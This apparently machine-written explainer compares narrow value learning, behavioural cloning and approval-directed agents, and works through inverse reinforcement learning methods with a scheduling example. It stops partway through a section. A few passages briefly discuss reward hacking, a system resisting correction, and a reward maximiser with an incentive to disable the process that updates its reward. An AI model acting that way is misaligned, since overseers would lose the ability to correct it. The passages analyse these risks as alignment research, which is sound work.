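# Narrow value learning: what it is, and how it differs from behavioural cloning and approval-directed agents

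## Three ways to learn what a person wants

In narrow value learning, an AI system learns what a person wants within a bounded domain, such as scheduling meetings or fixing software, without trying to learn everything else the person values. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed this approach in the 2010s alongside two related proposals. One was to have the system imitate a person, which in its simplest form is behavioural cloning. The other was the approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects a person would rate highest. The three overlap enough that people who work on them still disagree about where one stops and the next begins, and about what "narrow" covers.

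In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano gives the example of an assistant that learns its user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone. The assistant helps with those goals, but does not pursue a scheme for the user's career or try to work out whether the user would lead a better life without the appointment. It may point out mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes, such as having offered ten o'clock to two different people.

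### The vocabulary, worked on one appointment

The assistant needs a rule, called a policy, for choosing what to do next based on the calendars and email thread it can see. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) defines a policy as a function that assigns a probability to every available action in each state of the environment. For instance, if ten o'clock on Tuesday is free in all the calendars, the assistant might offer it with probability 0.9 and check with the user with probability 0.1. A policy can work very well without containing any statement of what the appointment is for.

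A reward function supplies that statement, or a crude version of it, by assigning each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose the function gives one point for an appointment on Tuesday and subtracts half a point for each person who has to move something. A Tuesday slot that suits everyone scores 1. One that forces two people to rearrange their day scores 0, the same as giving up on Tuesday, which a user who badly needs Tuesday would find absurd. Marklund and colleagues rank policies by their expected average reward per time step over an indefinitely long run. This measure doesn't specify how the system should earn the reward, so an assistant that plans with a reward function may find a solution the user never tried, such as holding the meeting in a building where everyone already has to be that day.

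Either a policy or a reward function can be learned from demonstrations. A demonstration is a record of what a person did in a situation. Here, it consists of an old email thread, the calendars as they stood that day, and the reply the user sent. With a few hundred demonstrations, an engineer can train a policy directly to output the reply the user would have written, which is called behavioural cloning. The engineer can also treat the same demonstrations as evidence about the user's aims and look for a reward function that would explain the replies, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

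The records don't establish why the person acted as they did. A terminal goal is something a person wants for itself, and an instrumental goal is something they want because it leads to something else. Tuesday is almost certainly instrumental, perhaps because a contract lapses on Wednesday. Sparing the colleagues trouble could be either, since the user may care about them or may only need their goodwill next month, and the emails would look the same in both cases.

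Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whose assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she wants the ice cream but eats vegetables for her health, the assistant would do better to find her a healthier ice cream. They argue that common reward learning methods fail to distinguish the two cases because people choose partly based on what they expect to follow, and the methods assign the reward for the end to the means. In the Tuesday example, the learned reward function would reward Tuesday itself. This does no harm until the other side extends the contract to Friday, after which the assistant keeps disturbing people about Tuesday even though it no longer matters.

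The last term, distribution shift, means a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose everyone the user met with during training worked in London, and the user then takes on a client in Singapore. An assistant that copies old replies offers four in the afternoon, as the user always did, which is close to midnight for the client. An assistant with the half-point reward function does no better, because the client's calendar is empty at midnight and nobody has to move anything, so the slot scores a full point. The user still wants to avoid inconveniencing people, but the assistant had learned a stand-in for that wish that worked only while everyone was in London.

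### Approve, tell, prefer

Christiano gave each of his three kinds of system a one-line definition:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

These three approaches are very similar. They usually choose the same email, and it takes a slightly contrived case to show the difference. Suppose the user never opens other people's calendars and would tell the assistant to offer ten o'clock. One colleague's calendar shows a hospital visit across town that ends at 9:45. The imitation learner offers ten o'clock, as the user would.

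The approval-directed agent, as Christiano describes it in *Approval directed agents*, estimates the rating a person named Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent usually predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking him for it. A user who considered the appointment at length would open the calendar and rate eleven o'clock higher than ten, so the agent offers eleven. The narrow value learner also offers eleven, but because it has learned that the user wants to avoid inconveniencing people and infers that ten would inconvenience someone.

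Even this case depends on how "tell" is read. If the user gets time to think before telling, the imitation learner also offers eleven. Imitation can also be defined by what a person would do, rather than what they would tell the system to do. In *Imitation-based agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the system outputs behaviour that matches as closely as possible what a reference human would do. People tell their assistants to do things they would never do themselves, such as checking nine calendars, so the two definitions of imitation can differ from each other about as much as either differs from approval.

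Christiano called all three kinds of system act-based agents because each serves the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done next as a step towards their ultimate goals. When choosing what email to send, an act-based agent picks the one the user would want sent, while a system that optimised how the user's whole year turned out would pick one for its effect on the year. Christiano argued that this focus on short-term preferences makes act-based agents tolerant of errors in their model of the user, but he conceded that they have only as much foresight as the user has.

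"Short-term" here does not mean hasty. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, a forum post on the terminology, explains the phrase in its title as what a person would want to happen in the near term, given a long time to think about it. The post illustrates this with AlphaZero, a chess-playing program. Winning the game corresponds to the long-term preference. The move that the program's neural network proposes at a glance corresponds to the short-term preference, and the move that comes out of a very long search corresponds to the short-term preference on reflection. In the appointment case, ten o'clock is the glance and eleven is what survives a look at the calendars. Nor does "short-term" mean quite the same as "narrow". Christiano once used the two interchangeably and no longer does, as Wei Dai records in his *list of resolved confusions about ida*. (IDA, or iterated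 distillation and amplification, was Christiano's programme for building agents of this kind.)

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects the IDA algorithms and tries to preserve approval-direction without them, while granting that two problems remain open. First, a capable system would need billions of judgments about its plans, far more than people could supply, so it needs a learned substitute for the human judge, and the substitute's judgments may diverge from the human's. Second, a judge who does not understand a plan cannot rate it well.

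### The ambitious alternative

Unlike act-based agents, ambitious value learning aims to learn a person's values fully enough to judge any outcome. Christiano describes an extreme case, a system that could keep pursuing its user's goals after the user's death, or rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might pursue subgoals very different from the user's own because those would serve the user better. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines the approach as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. This function is a score that can depend on the whole history of events. The system then exceeds human performance by maximising that function. Both researchers think this is hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about what they want, and there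 are no settled criteria for answering questions about situations nobody has met before.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this inconsistency by asking online participants, 30 in one study and 82 in another, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw the same six pairs of patients repeatedly, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. On pairs where almost everyone agreed, people in the larger study stuck to their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time. On the controversial pairs, they did so 86 to 88 percent of the time. Because the measure counts each person's more frequent choice, it cannot fall below 50 percent, so the drop is larger than it looks. Accidental clicks probably do not explain it, since participants in that study had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2 percent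 of trials. Choosing between kidney patients on five listed features is itself a bounded task, so the result is a concern for narrow value learning too, wherever the question is hard. Most questions about a Tuesday appointment are presumably more like the uncontroversial pairs.

Shah writes in *What is narrow value learning?* that people have not yet developed criteria for evaluating situations they have never seen. Christiano's examples include population ethics (the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist) and which creatures to care about. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological studies in which people in unfamiliar contexts form their preferences as they make decisions. The paper limits this claim to preferences over the available actions, and a person's underlying values may well be steadier,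 but a system still cannot learn a preference before the person has formed it.

Shah makes generous assumptions to see how far the ambitious approach could go in principle. For example, he assumes that experiments could place people in simulated worlds with false memories. A commenter objected that a person with different memories may be a different person with different values. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

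In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano adds a difficulty that more data would not remove. Even with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it, he thinks that working out what the person wants is still an open problem. A perfectly accurate model of the person only reproduces their behaviour, including their mistakes. To do better, the system has to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes, and the table does not mark them. In a sufficiently narrow domain, people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, so the inference can work. Booking an appointment is closer to driving from one place to another, where he thinks the inference can work, than to designing a city or running a company, where he thinks it probably cannot.

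This does not make the narrow approach sufficient. Christiano points out that a clever enough machine could make long-term plans significantly better than human ones, and that people will eventually want to use such plans. He guessed that narrow learning would take us further than it first appears, partly because people have an instrumental goal of "remaining in effective control" of their AI systems, which a system could learn.

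It can be hard to tell which of Christiano's three categories a training method belongs to. A recent example is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed on a podcast with Filan (2025). MONA addresses multi-step reward hacking, where a system gets a high score through a sequence of actions its designers did not want. It does this by optimising actions myopically against a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good. The name suggests an approval-directed agent. But a collection of such judgments is also a kind of reward function, which is what a value learner acquires, and if the human approves only of what they would have told the system to do, the result is hard to distinguish from imitation. The classification matters if it helps to predict whether the system can do better than the person it learned from, and what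 it will do about the client in Singapore.

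## What "narrow" means: two definitions and what each includes

Whether a method such as MONA counts as narrow value learning depends on which definition is used. Christiano's 2015 definition is based on what a system learns, while Shah's, from January 2019, is based on how a system behaves, so a system can meet one without meeting the other. The two researchers also differ on whether behavioural cloning and approval-directed agents are kinds of narrow value learning or alternatives to it.

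### Learning what someone is trying to do

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes a spectrum of ways to interpret the aim of building an AI system that learns what a person wants and helps them get it, with the ambitious approach at one end and the narrow approach at the other. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing. Besides the Tuesday appointment, he gives the example of a programmer who wants to fix a particular bug without introducing new problems. In both examples, the system needs to learn a subgoal and a constraint on how to reach it. An assistant that learned only the subgoal might stop a program from crashing by deleting the feature that crashes.

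Christiano thought people interested in AI safety for its own sake mostly had the ambitious definition in mind, while more practical researchers had the narrow one. He set a modest standard for the narrow approach. Where a person's preferences are inconsistent or unsettled, he would be happy with a system that does at least as well as a human and makes changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements. The debugging assistant can fix the bug without deciding whether its user ought to care more about speed or about readable code.

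He was less sure how far a goal can be from what the person is doing now and still count as narrow. In *Act based agents* he sketched a scale from broad to narrow preferences. Preferences about consequences, such as wanting people to respect one's research team, are towards the broad end, and a preference for living a fulfilling life is broader still. Preferences about the next move are towards the narrow end, and preferences about single steps in the thinking that produces the move are narrower still. He wrote that it was unclear what "narrow" meant on this scale, where on it a system's errors would do little damage, or where learning was feasible.

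The word "instrumental" does not settle this either. A programmer may want a test to pass so that a release goes out on Friday, and want the Friday release in order to get promoted. All of these goals are instrumental, but Christiano did not want a narrow learner to take up the promotion as its own project. His definition works best if it emphasises the goals a person is visibly working on at the moment.

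### Producing the behaviour someone wants

Shah defined narrow value learning as producing the behaviour we want in some narrow domain, without expecting the system to generalise to novel circumstances. He deliberately did not require the system to infer values, so that the definition would include imitation learning and meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to learn new ones quickly. Both can produce the behaviour people want without explicitly representing anyone's preferences. He added that any method that scales to human intelligence will in practice have to infer preferences, "though perhaps implicitly".

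On Shah's definition, a narrow system can be better than people at its task. The simplest kind imitates its supervisor, which limits it to her level of performance. But a supervisor can often recognise the behaviour she wants even if she could not produce it herself, so a system that learns from her judgments can outperform her. She can also teach a system to do jobs she would rather not do, such as handling hot objects. The system is narrow because people expect it to behave well only in a limited range of situations.

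By this standard, nearly all existing research on preference learning is narrow. Shah included most work on inverse reinforcement learning, because the early algorithms aimed to match the demonstrations and the few that went further aimed to generalise only a little.

On this account, every case of narrow value learning gives sensible results on some domain or distribution of inputs, so Shah could rank cases by how broad that distribution is. An algorithm that works out what food he likes is very specific, while one that works out his life goals and helps him achieve them in the short and long term is very general. If the distribution covers all possible inputs, the system behaves well everywhere, which Shah called reminiscent of ambitious value learning.

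It is only reminiscent because, as Shah admitted with some annoyance, he had defined the two terms on different bases. In *What is ambitious value learning?* he presents the ambitious approach as a solution to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system. Computing that behaviour is a further problem. A specification may be hopelessly impractical and still succeed, since it may assume unlimited computing power and as many questions to a human as it likes. These assumptions let him set aside several practical troubles:

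- A system may act on its learned utility function before learning has settled on the right one.
- The world may change so that the function no longer fits it.
- Training may get stuck on a mediocre solution, either while learning the function or while maximising it.

Those allowances don't apply to narrow value learning, because Shah judges it by what the system actually does. So the most general form of narrow value learning is ambitious value learning plus some way of getting the behaviour in practice. For this he suggested deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to collect reward.

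Two contrived examples show how the definitions differ. Suppose a scheduling assistant has learned exactly what its user is trying to do, but plans so badly that it books meetings almost at random. It has learned the user's subgoals, as Christiano's definition requires, but it fails Shah's because nobody wants its behaviour. Now suppose an office only ever sends two hundred kinds of request, and its assistant is a table with a good reply to each. Shah's definition covers the table, but it is hard to see what instrumental value the table has learned.

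### Whether a good imitator learns values anyway

A commenter on Shah's post thought that behavioural cloning and approval-directed agents are subsets of narrow value learning on Shah's definition but disjoint from it on Christiano's. To prevent confusion, the commenter pointed out the difference and asked whether Shah had meant to give the term a second meaning.

Shah agreed with the first half but was unsure about the second. He said he would have included both approaches under Christiano's definition too, because a sufficiently good cloner or approval-directed agent would need to learn instrumental goals and values to work effectively in a domain. He had reused the term intentionally because he thought the two definitions described the same thing in different ways.

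Shah's argument is plausible as a claim about prediction. A cloned assistant can rely on surface patterns while requests stay familiar. When a request is unlike any in its training data, the assistant will predict the user's reply better if it has learned that the user dislikes inconveniencing people, because that fact explains many replies. This learning is implicit, because no engineer asked for it and no part of the system is labelled "goal", but that seems a poor reason to deny that it is learning.

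The first of two problems with using this definition to classify systems is the phrase "sufficiently good". The same training method would produce a narrow value learner in a hard domain with plenty of data, and something else in an easy domain where memorised replies are enough, so a system can't be classified by its training method alone.

The other problem is that a cloner uses its knowledge to predict the user rather than to help them. In the case of the colleague whose hospital visit ends at 9:45, a cloner might have learned that the user wants to spare people trouble and that the user never opens their calendars. Both facts help it predict the email the user would write, so it offers ten o'clock. A narrow value learner with the same two facts acts on the first, treats the second as an oversight, and offers eleven. Christiano's description of narrow learning includes helping the user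 as well as learning what they value. He writes of a value learner that pursues its user's instrumental goals "using all of its ingenuity".

The approval-directed agent is harder to classify. To predict a person's considered rating, it needs a good idea of what that person is trying to achieve, and it may send an email the person would never have written. It differs from the value learner only when the person's considered rating would fail to reflect something they care about.

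Christiano's usage supports the commenter's view. He described his arguments for the narrow approach as mostly similar to the reasons approval-directed agents or direct mimicry might work, treating the three as separate proposals with similar merits. Years later he wrote that he mostly thinks of narrow value learning as a substitute for imitation learning or approval-direction. "Disjoint" may still be slightly too strong, since one system could combine them.

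| System | Shah's domain definition | Christiano's instrumental definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloner that behaves well in its domain | Included | A separate approach in Christiano's usage; Shah would include it if it is good enough |
| Approval-directed agent that behaves well in its domain | Included | A separate approach in Christiano's usage; Shah would include it if it is good enough |
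| System that infers what the user is trying to do in one task and acts on it well | Included | Included |
| System that learns the user's subgoals but plans badly | Excluded | Meets the learning half of the definition only |
| System that learns the user's life goals and helps achieve them | Included, at the broad end | Excluded, as ambitious value learning |

The two definitions differ as much on the last row as they do on cloning, though the last row gets less attention. Shah's ranking has no upper limit, so a system that helps with everything its user will ever want can still be a case of narrow value learning, whereas Christiano's term excludes it.

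### Which preferences count

Christiano used to treat "narrow" and "short-term" as interchangeable, which also led him to write of "narrow preferences". He later said he had only ever used "narrow" to distinguish two goals one might have when doing value learning, but retracted this when a reader pointed to *Act based agents*. After this exchange, "narrow" remained in use for describing what a learner sets out to learn, as in "narrow value learning", but not for naming a kind of preference.

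The distinction is useful because "narrow preferences" suggests preferences that a person formed without much thought. One participant in the discussion of Wei Dai's *list of resolved confusions about ida* took the phrase roughly that way, as describing a system that does what the user said even if the user would reject it on reflection. Christiano called the target of such a system "preferences-as-elicited". When he writes "preferences" without qualification, he usually means preferences on reflection, with helpful AI assistants to consult, if that turns out to be a good way to find out what the person actually wants.

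Commenters objected that this terminology is backwards, because it uses the plain word for the idealised target and the clumsy one for what an engineer is most likely to train a system on by accident. One reason Christiano gave for his choice is that a user may want help staying in control and well informed. This preference makes little sense as an elicited one, because a user who has lost control without noticing will say that everything is fine. He did not claim that reflection always finds the right answer. A person might become selfish while reflecting and end up with values opposed to their current ones.

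The phrase "behaviour that we want" in Shah's definition has the same ambiguity. Suppose a user tells the assistant to offer ten o'clock but would regret it after checking the calendars. An assistant that offers ten does what the user wants as elicited, but not what the user wants on reflection. Anyone who says that a system has learned to behave well in its domain has to say which of these they measured.

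### Christiano's case for staying narrow

Christiano gave three arguments for his view that the narrow approach reaches further than it seems to.

His first argument concerns people's instrumental goals. Some of these are very general, such as staying in effective control of one's AI systems, acquiring resources and influence, and better understanding the world and one's own wants. A system that learned these goals could pursue them with great skill. It would not necessarily lose out to less scrupulous competitors, and the resources it gathered would stay under its user's control if the user preferred that. The system would need a robust version of a concept like "meaningful control", but it would not need to resolve cases where people's intuitions conflict. It also would not need to handle situations radically unlike its training data, because it could keep collecting data and asking its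 users questions as the way they interact with it changes.

This argument has weakened somewhat since 2015, partly because of Christiano's own later comments. He wrote that an agent trained with narrow value learning is probably not both aligned and competitive enough to match whatever strategies its rivals use to gain influence. He had come to see narrow value learning as one step in building an AI system, where a fast model learns to do what a slower, more carefully supervised process would do. Dai also lists a problem with control. A system that serves what its user would want on reflection may correctly learn that the user wants to be able to correct it today, but still resist correction because it wrongly concludes that the user would change their mind after more thought.

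Christiano also argues that even if a system cannot infer what people want for the distant future, it might infer enough about their preferences to help them think. Many reasoning errors, such as forgetting an objection one meant to answer, presumably run against what the person is trying to do at that moment, so a system can recognise and correct them without knowing anything about the person's ultimate values. More time, a large community of advisers and automated tools could improve deliberation further. This improved deliberation could then define value, so that an outcome is good to the extent that the person would judge it good at the end of the process.

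A commenter doubted that human deliberation is safe for the reason this argument requires. It may be safe only because people can't do everything they want to do while deliberating. The commenter imagined someone who wants to alter their own mind to become completely certain that God exists, before thinking any further. Because they can't, they keep thinking and eventually realise that complete certainty was a bad idea. An assistant that served this person's short-term objectives, and had the technology, would have made the alteration before they could reconsider. The objection is strongest for powerful assistants, because one that can only tidy up a person's notes removes few of the constraints that protect them.

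The remaining argument, which Christiano calls bootstrapping, is that people who work with AI assistants may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. An assistant that pursues only its user's current subgoals would then be enough. This partly answers the worry that such assistants have only as much foresight as the user, since good assistants increase the user's foresight. The argument depends on the user still being able to follow the plans that the assistants help to make.

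Christiano expected effective narrow value learning to make AI systems, even superintelligent ones, much easier to control, but said that nobody understood the relationship very well.

### Learning means without knowing the ends

All three arguments rely on a system that can learn a person's short-term goals and keep up as they change. Under the 2019 repost of Christiano's essay, a commenter pressed Shah on whether such a system is possible, because instrumental values go out of date. For example, someone who values US dollars will stop valuing them if dollars no longer buy anything. The commenter asked how a narrow value learner would know that this had happened.

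Shah replied that by default it wouldn't. Someone would have to work to keep the system doing what its user wants, and he knew of no research on the question. He thought the system might be able to recognise when it needed new data. Until the data arrived, it could carry on as before and keep its options open where it was unsure. He was thinking of a slow drift in the user's priorities, which causes compounding errors if nobody corrects for it. He did not expect sudden changes that would make the earlier goal catastrophic.

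Another commenter proposed treating the need for fresh data and how much a system tries to learn as separate questions. When reading Christiano, this commenter had taken "narrow" to refer to the scope of the task, but Shah seemed to use it for the amount of feedback an algorithm needs. The commenter suggested a two-by-two grid in which a system tries to learn either all of a person's values or only some instrumental subset, and either does or does not depend on feedback.

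Each cell of the grid has an example. Christiano's system that keeps running after its user's death has learned all of the user's values and gets no further feedback. Another system could try to learn all of its user's values and keep asking questions. A scheduling assistant that checks in every week has learned some of its user's values and gets ongoing feedback. The same assistant would get no further feedback if it were trained once and then left alone.

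Shah replied that he had not meant to define "narrow" by feedback. He meant that a system which acts on its own for a very long time (he suggested centuries) and has learned only narrow values must have some feedback to keep it on track, since the instrumental values will change in that time. A scheduling assistant that nobody retrains is therefore reliable only while its user's circumstances stay roughly the same. Feedback also creates a risk, because a system that maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to switch off the process that would revise the estimate. The commenter suggested training the system to expect such strong disapproval of tampering that no gain could outweigh it. Shah had not considered this before and found it promising.

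The first commenter's deeper objection was that a system cannot learn instrumental values well without some grasp of terminal ones. One kind of learner might list the resources its user values and how much each is worth in circumstances it has already seen. Such a list would be fairly easy to learn but would generalise badly. A more useful learner would understand "resources" as a general concept, so it could tell what counts as a resource in a new environment and how to trade one off against another. Shah said he had something closer to the second in mind. The commenter could not see how a system would do this without at least a rough idea of what the resources are for. People can do it, but they have a fairly good idea of one another's terminal values and rely heavily on it.

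The same objection applies to the fallback of keeping options open, because which options are worth keeping depends on what someone might later want them for. The commenter compared this to a big multiplication table, which is simple for anyone who knows multiplication but very hard to extend for someone who has learned it as separate facts. In the Tuesday appointment example, an assistant that has learned only that its user wants Tuesday has no basis for choosing between Monday and Thursday if Tuesday falls through. It would need to know that a contract lapses on Wednesday to see that Monday is the better choice.

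Shah accepted much of this. He expected the system to have some idea of people's terminal values, and at least to predict that they don't want to die, want conscious experience to continue into the future, and probably want happiness rather than suffering. It would use this knowledge to interpret their narrower goals, but would not be able to turn it into a function to maximise. The commenter compared such a system to a human assistant, who knows a good deal about what the boss wants from life but does not try to maximise it directly. On this view, narrow value learning is a way of using explicit algorithms to build corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct and modify it. Shah liked that description better than any other so far, though it still felt slightly wrong to him. He asked readers to treat most of what he said as speculation.

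His reply keeps the narrow approach viable, but it changes what "narrow" can mean. If a narrow learner has to know something about terminal values, Christiano's definition cannot require it to learn only instrumental values. The system is narrow because of the goals it acts on. An engineer who could inspect everything the assistant knows about its user still could not tell whether it was a narrow value learner, an ambitious one, or a very good behavioural cloner, because all three might know the same things.

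### Standards that come with a role

Both definitions take their target from what somebody wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes using a system's job to set the limits of its values. It rejects the assumption that an AI system aligned with a person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible. Preferences change and conflict from one context to another, and people construct them from reasons and values that a single score may fail to capture.

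They do allow for learned reward functions in narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to put their values on one scale. The scheduling assistant's reward function puts values on one scale when it treats one Tuesday as worth two disrupted days. Most people would accept that trade-off for ordinary meetings, but few would if one of the appointments to be moved were for surgery. So even within one domain, the reward function works only where people accept the trade-off.

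Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with normative standards that suit its social role. A system with a limited scope would follow criteria specific to its task or context, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on these standards.

Suppose the user of the scheduling assistant starts arranging meetings to find out why a colleague keeps going to the hospital. The user is currently pursuing this subgoal, so a system that fits Christiano's definition would learn it and might help. A standard for schedulers would presumably forbid such help to any user, because colleagues have a stake in how schedulers behave and would not agree to a standard that allowed prying. Shah's phrase "behaviour that we want" does not specify who "we" are. Dai's list includes a related point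 about Christiano's programme, whose systems would in reality serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and even government agencies. Negotiated standards would at least make that mixture explicit.

The proposal is still a sketch. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review with brief arguments, and do not claim to settle any single thesis. An engineer would still have to get the standard into the system, whether through demonstrations, ratings or an inferred reward function. A role also sets a clear boundary only when the job is fairly well defined. People could probably agree on most of what a meeting scheduler should do, but a general-purpose assistant may have to advise its user on whether to change careers, and the ideal of a good assistant leaves much of that question open.

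## Learning a person's values within one domain

The steps for building a system that infers what its user wants are much the same under any definition of "narrow". The engineer first chooses the domain, then the evidence to learn from, makes an assumption about how the user's choices relate to what they want, and fits a reward function to the evidence. The system then uses that function to plan.

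### Setting up the problem

Fixing the domain largely means deciding which features of a situation can affect the score. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a highway driver, who weighs a safe following distance against a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and so on. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights. They remark that a driver's true reward is perhaps "personal happiness". To express this in terms a learning algorithm can use, they replace it with a short list of driving features.

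For the scheduling assistant, the list might have two entries: whether a slot is on Tuesday, and what share of the attendees would have to move something. With only two weights to learn, the assistant can learn a lot from a few hundred old emails. But it can't take into account anything missing from the list, so no number of emails would teach it to avoid meetings at midnight Singapore time.

A system can learn a user's values from demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations take little extra effort, since the user produces them in the course of ordinary work, and they show how the user handled real trade-offs. Comparisons take up more of the user's time, because someone has to show them two replies and ask which is better, but the user can judge replies they would never have thought of writing.

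The engineer also needs a model of how people choose. The simplest assumption is that the user always takes the best option, but a single careless email contradicts it. A looser assumption is that the user takes better options more often. This allows for mistakes but treats them as random, which they often are not.

Copying the user's replies would avoid most of this work, but a fitted reward function may carry over to calendars unlike those in the records. Abbeel and Ng point out that reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. To plan with a reward function, however, the system needs a way to predict or try out the consequences of its actions, and it will follow the function even where the function is wrong.

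### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, derives the condition for the case where the reward depends only on the current state. If the user always takes action a₁, that policy is optimal exactly when

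Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and every action a.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and each sum runs over all possible next states. V(s′) is the total reward the user can expect from s′ onwards, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. In words, the user's action must lead, on average, to a state at least as good as any other action would.

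Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. As a heuristic, they pick a reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other, worse policies, which standard linear programming can do efficiently. A user may only slightly prefer the slot they offered, but the method would still look for a reward function that makes the preference strong.

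#### Matching the user's results

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform well without identifying the right reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights. They then define a policy's feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

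μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected total reward of the policy is then w · μ(π). If the assistant's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the user's, its total reward is within ε of the user's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1:

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(user)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(user)‖ ≤ ε

Suppose each appointment is a single step. The user gets Tuesday 80 percent of the time and makes 10 percent of attendees move something, while the assistant gets Tuesday 77 percent of the time and makes 14 percent move something. The distance between (0.80, 0.10) and (0.77, 0.14) is 0.05, so the assistant scores at most 0.05 worse than the user, whether the user cares mostly about getting Tuesday or mostly about not making colleagues move things.

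To find such a policy, the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. It starts with an arbitrary policy and measures its feature expectations.
2. It looks for the weights under which the user outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, it stops.
4. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and returns to step 2.

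At the end, whatever the user's true weights are, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the user. An engineer can inspect the collection and choose one, or the system can pick one at random at the start of each task, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the user's.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and they calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, and a chance of at most δ of missing the target, it suffices to have

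m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) × log(2k / δ).

For two features, a one-step task, an error of 0.1 and a 95 percent chance of success, this comes to about 1,750 appointments. If γ is 0.9, so that the assistant has to look several steps ahead, it comes to a hundred times as many. These numbers are enough to guarantee the result, but a real system may need far fewer. If the chosen features miss part of the true reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest resulting error in the reward.

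The guarantee concerns performance, and Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm may never recover the user's actual reward function. The algorithm is therefore close to imitation. As Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out, step 2 learns to distinguish the user's behaviour from the system's attempts, and step 4 looks for a policy whose behaviour would pass as the user's.

#### Making better choices more likely

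Feature matching leaves another choice open, because many different patterns of behaviour produce the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits to nothing beyond what the averages require. Where actions have predictable results, this gives each possible course of action, or path, the probability

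P(path | w) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w),

where f(path) adds up the features along the path and Z(w) is the sum of the top line over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the user can offer a Tuesday slot that suits everyone, a Tuesday slot that disturbs one person, or a Wednesday slot that suits everyone. The earlier reward function for appointments scores these 1, 0.5 and 0. The formula predicts that the user will offer them about 51, 31 and 19 percent of the time. If every weight doubles, the predictions become 67, 24 and 9 percent. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently the user chooses, as well as what they prefer.

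The algorithm chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It adjusts each weight according to the average amount of the feature in the demonstrations minus the average amount the current model predicts. If the user got Tuesday 80 percent of the time and the model predicts 70 percent, Tuesday's weight goes up. At the best fit the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too. An occasional bad choice makes the fit only a little worse.

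Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route with 22 features, such as miles on fast roads and the number of hard left turns, and assumed that the weights stay the same whatever the destination. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403, given where each started and ended. The predicted route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4 percent for a model that chose the fastest route. Other ways of inferring a reward function reached 75.3 to 77.7 percent. The improvement over these methods was statistically significant but small, so most of the gain over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' trade-offs at all.

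In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah says that inferring a reward function may need less data than cloning actions and may generalise a little better. A commenter added that the two methods can behave differently even with plenty of data. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the system is capable enough to reproduce X but not Y. A cloner will try Y half the time and do something strange, while a system that has inferred a reward can stick to X, since a person who often does X must find it reasonably good.

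### Learning from comparisons

When the evidence consists of comparisons, the user sees two courses of action and says which is better. The usual model makes the user more likely to choose the one with the higher total reward, and most reliable when the difference is large:

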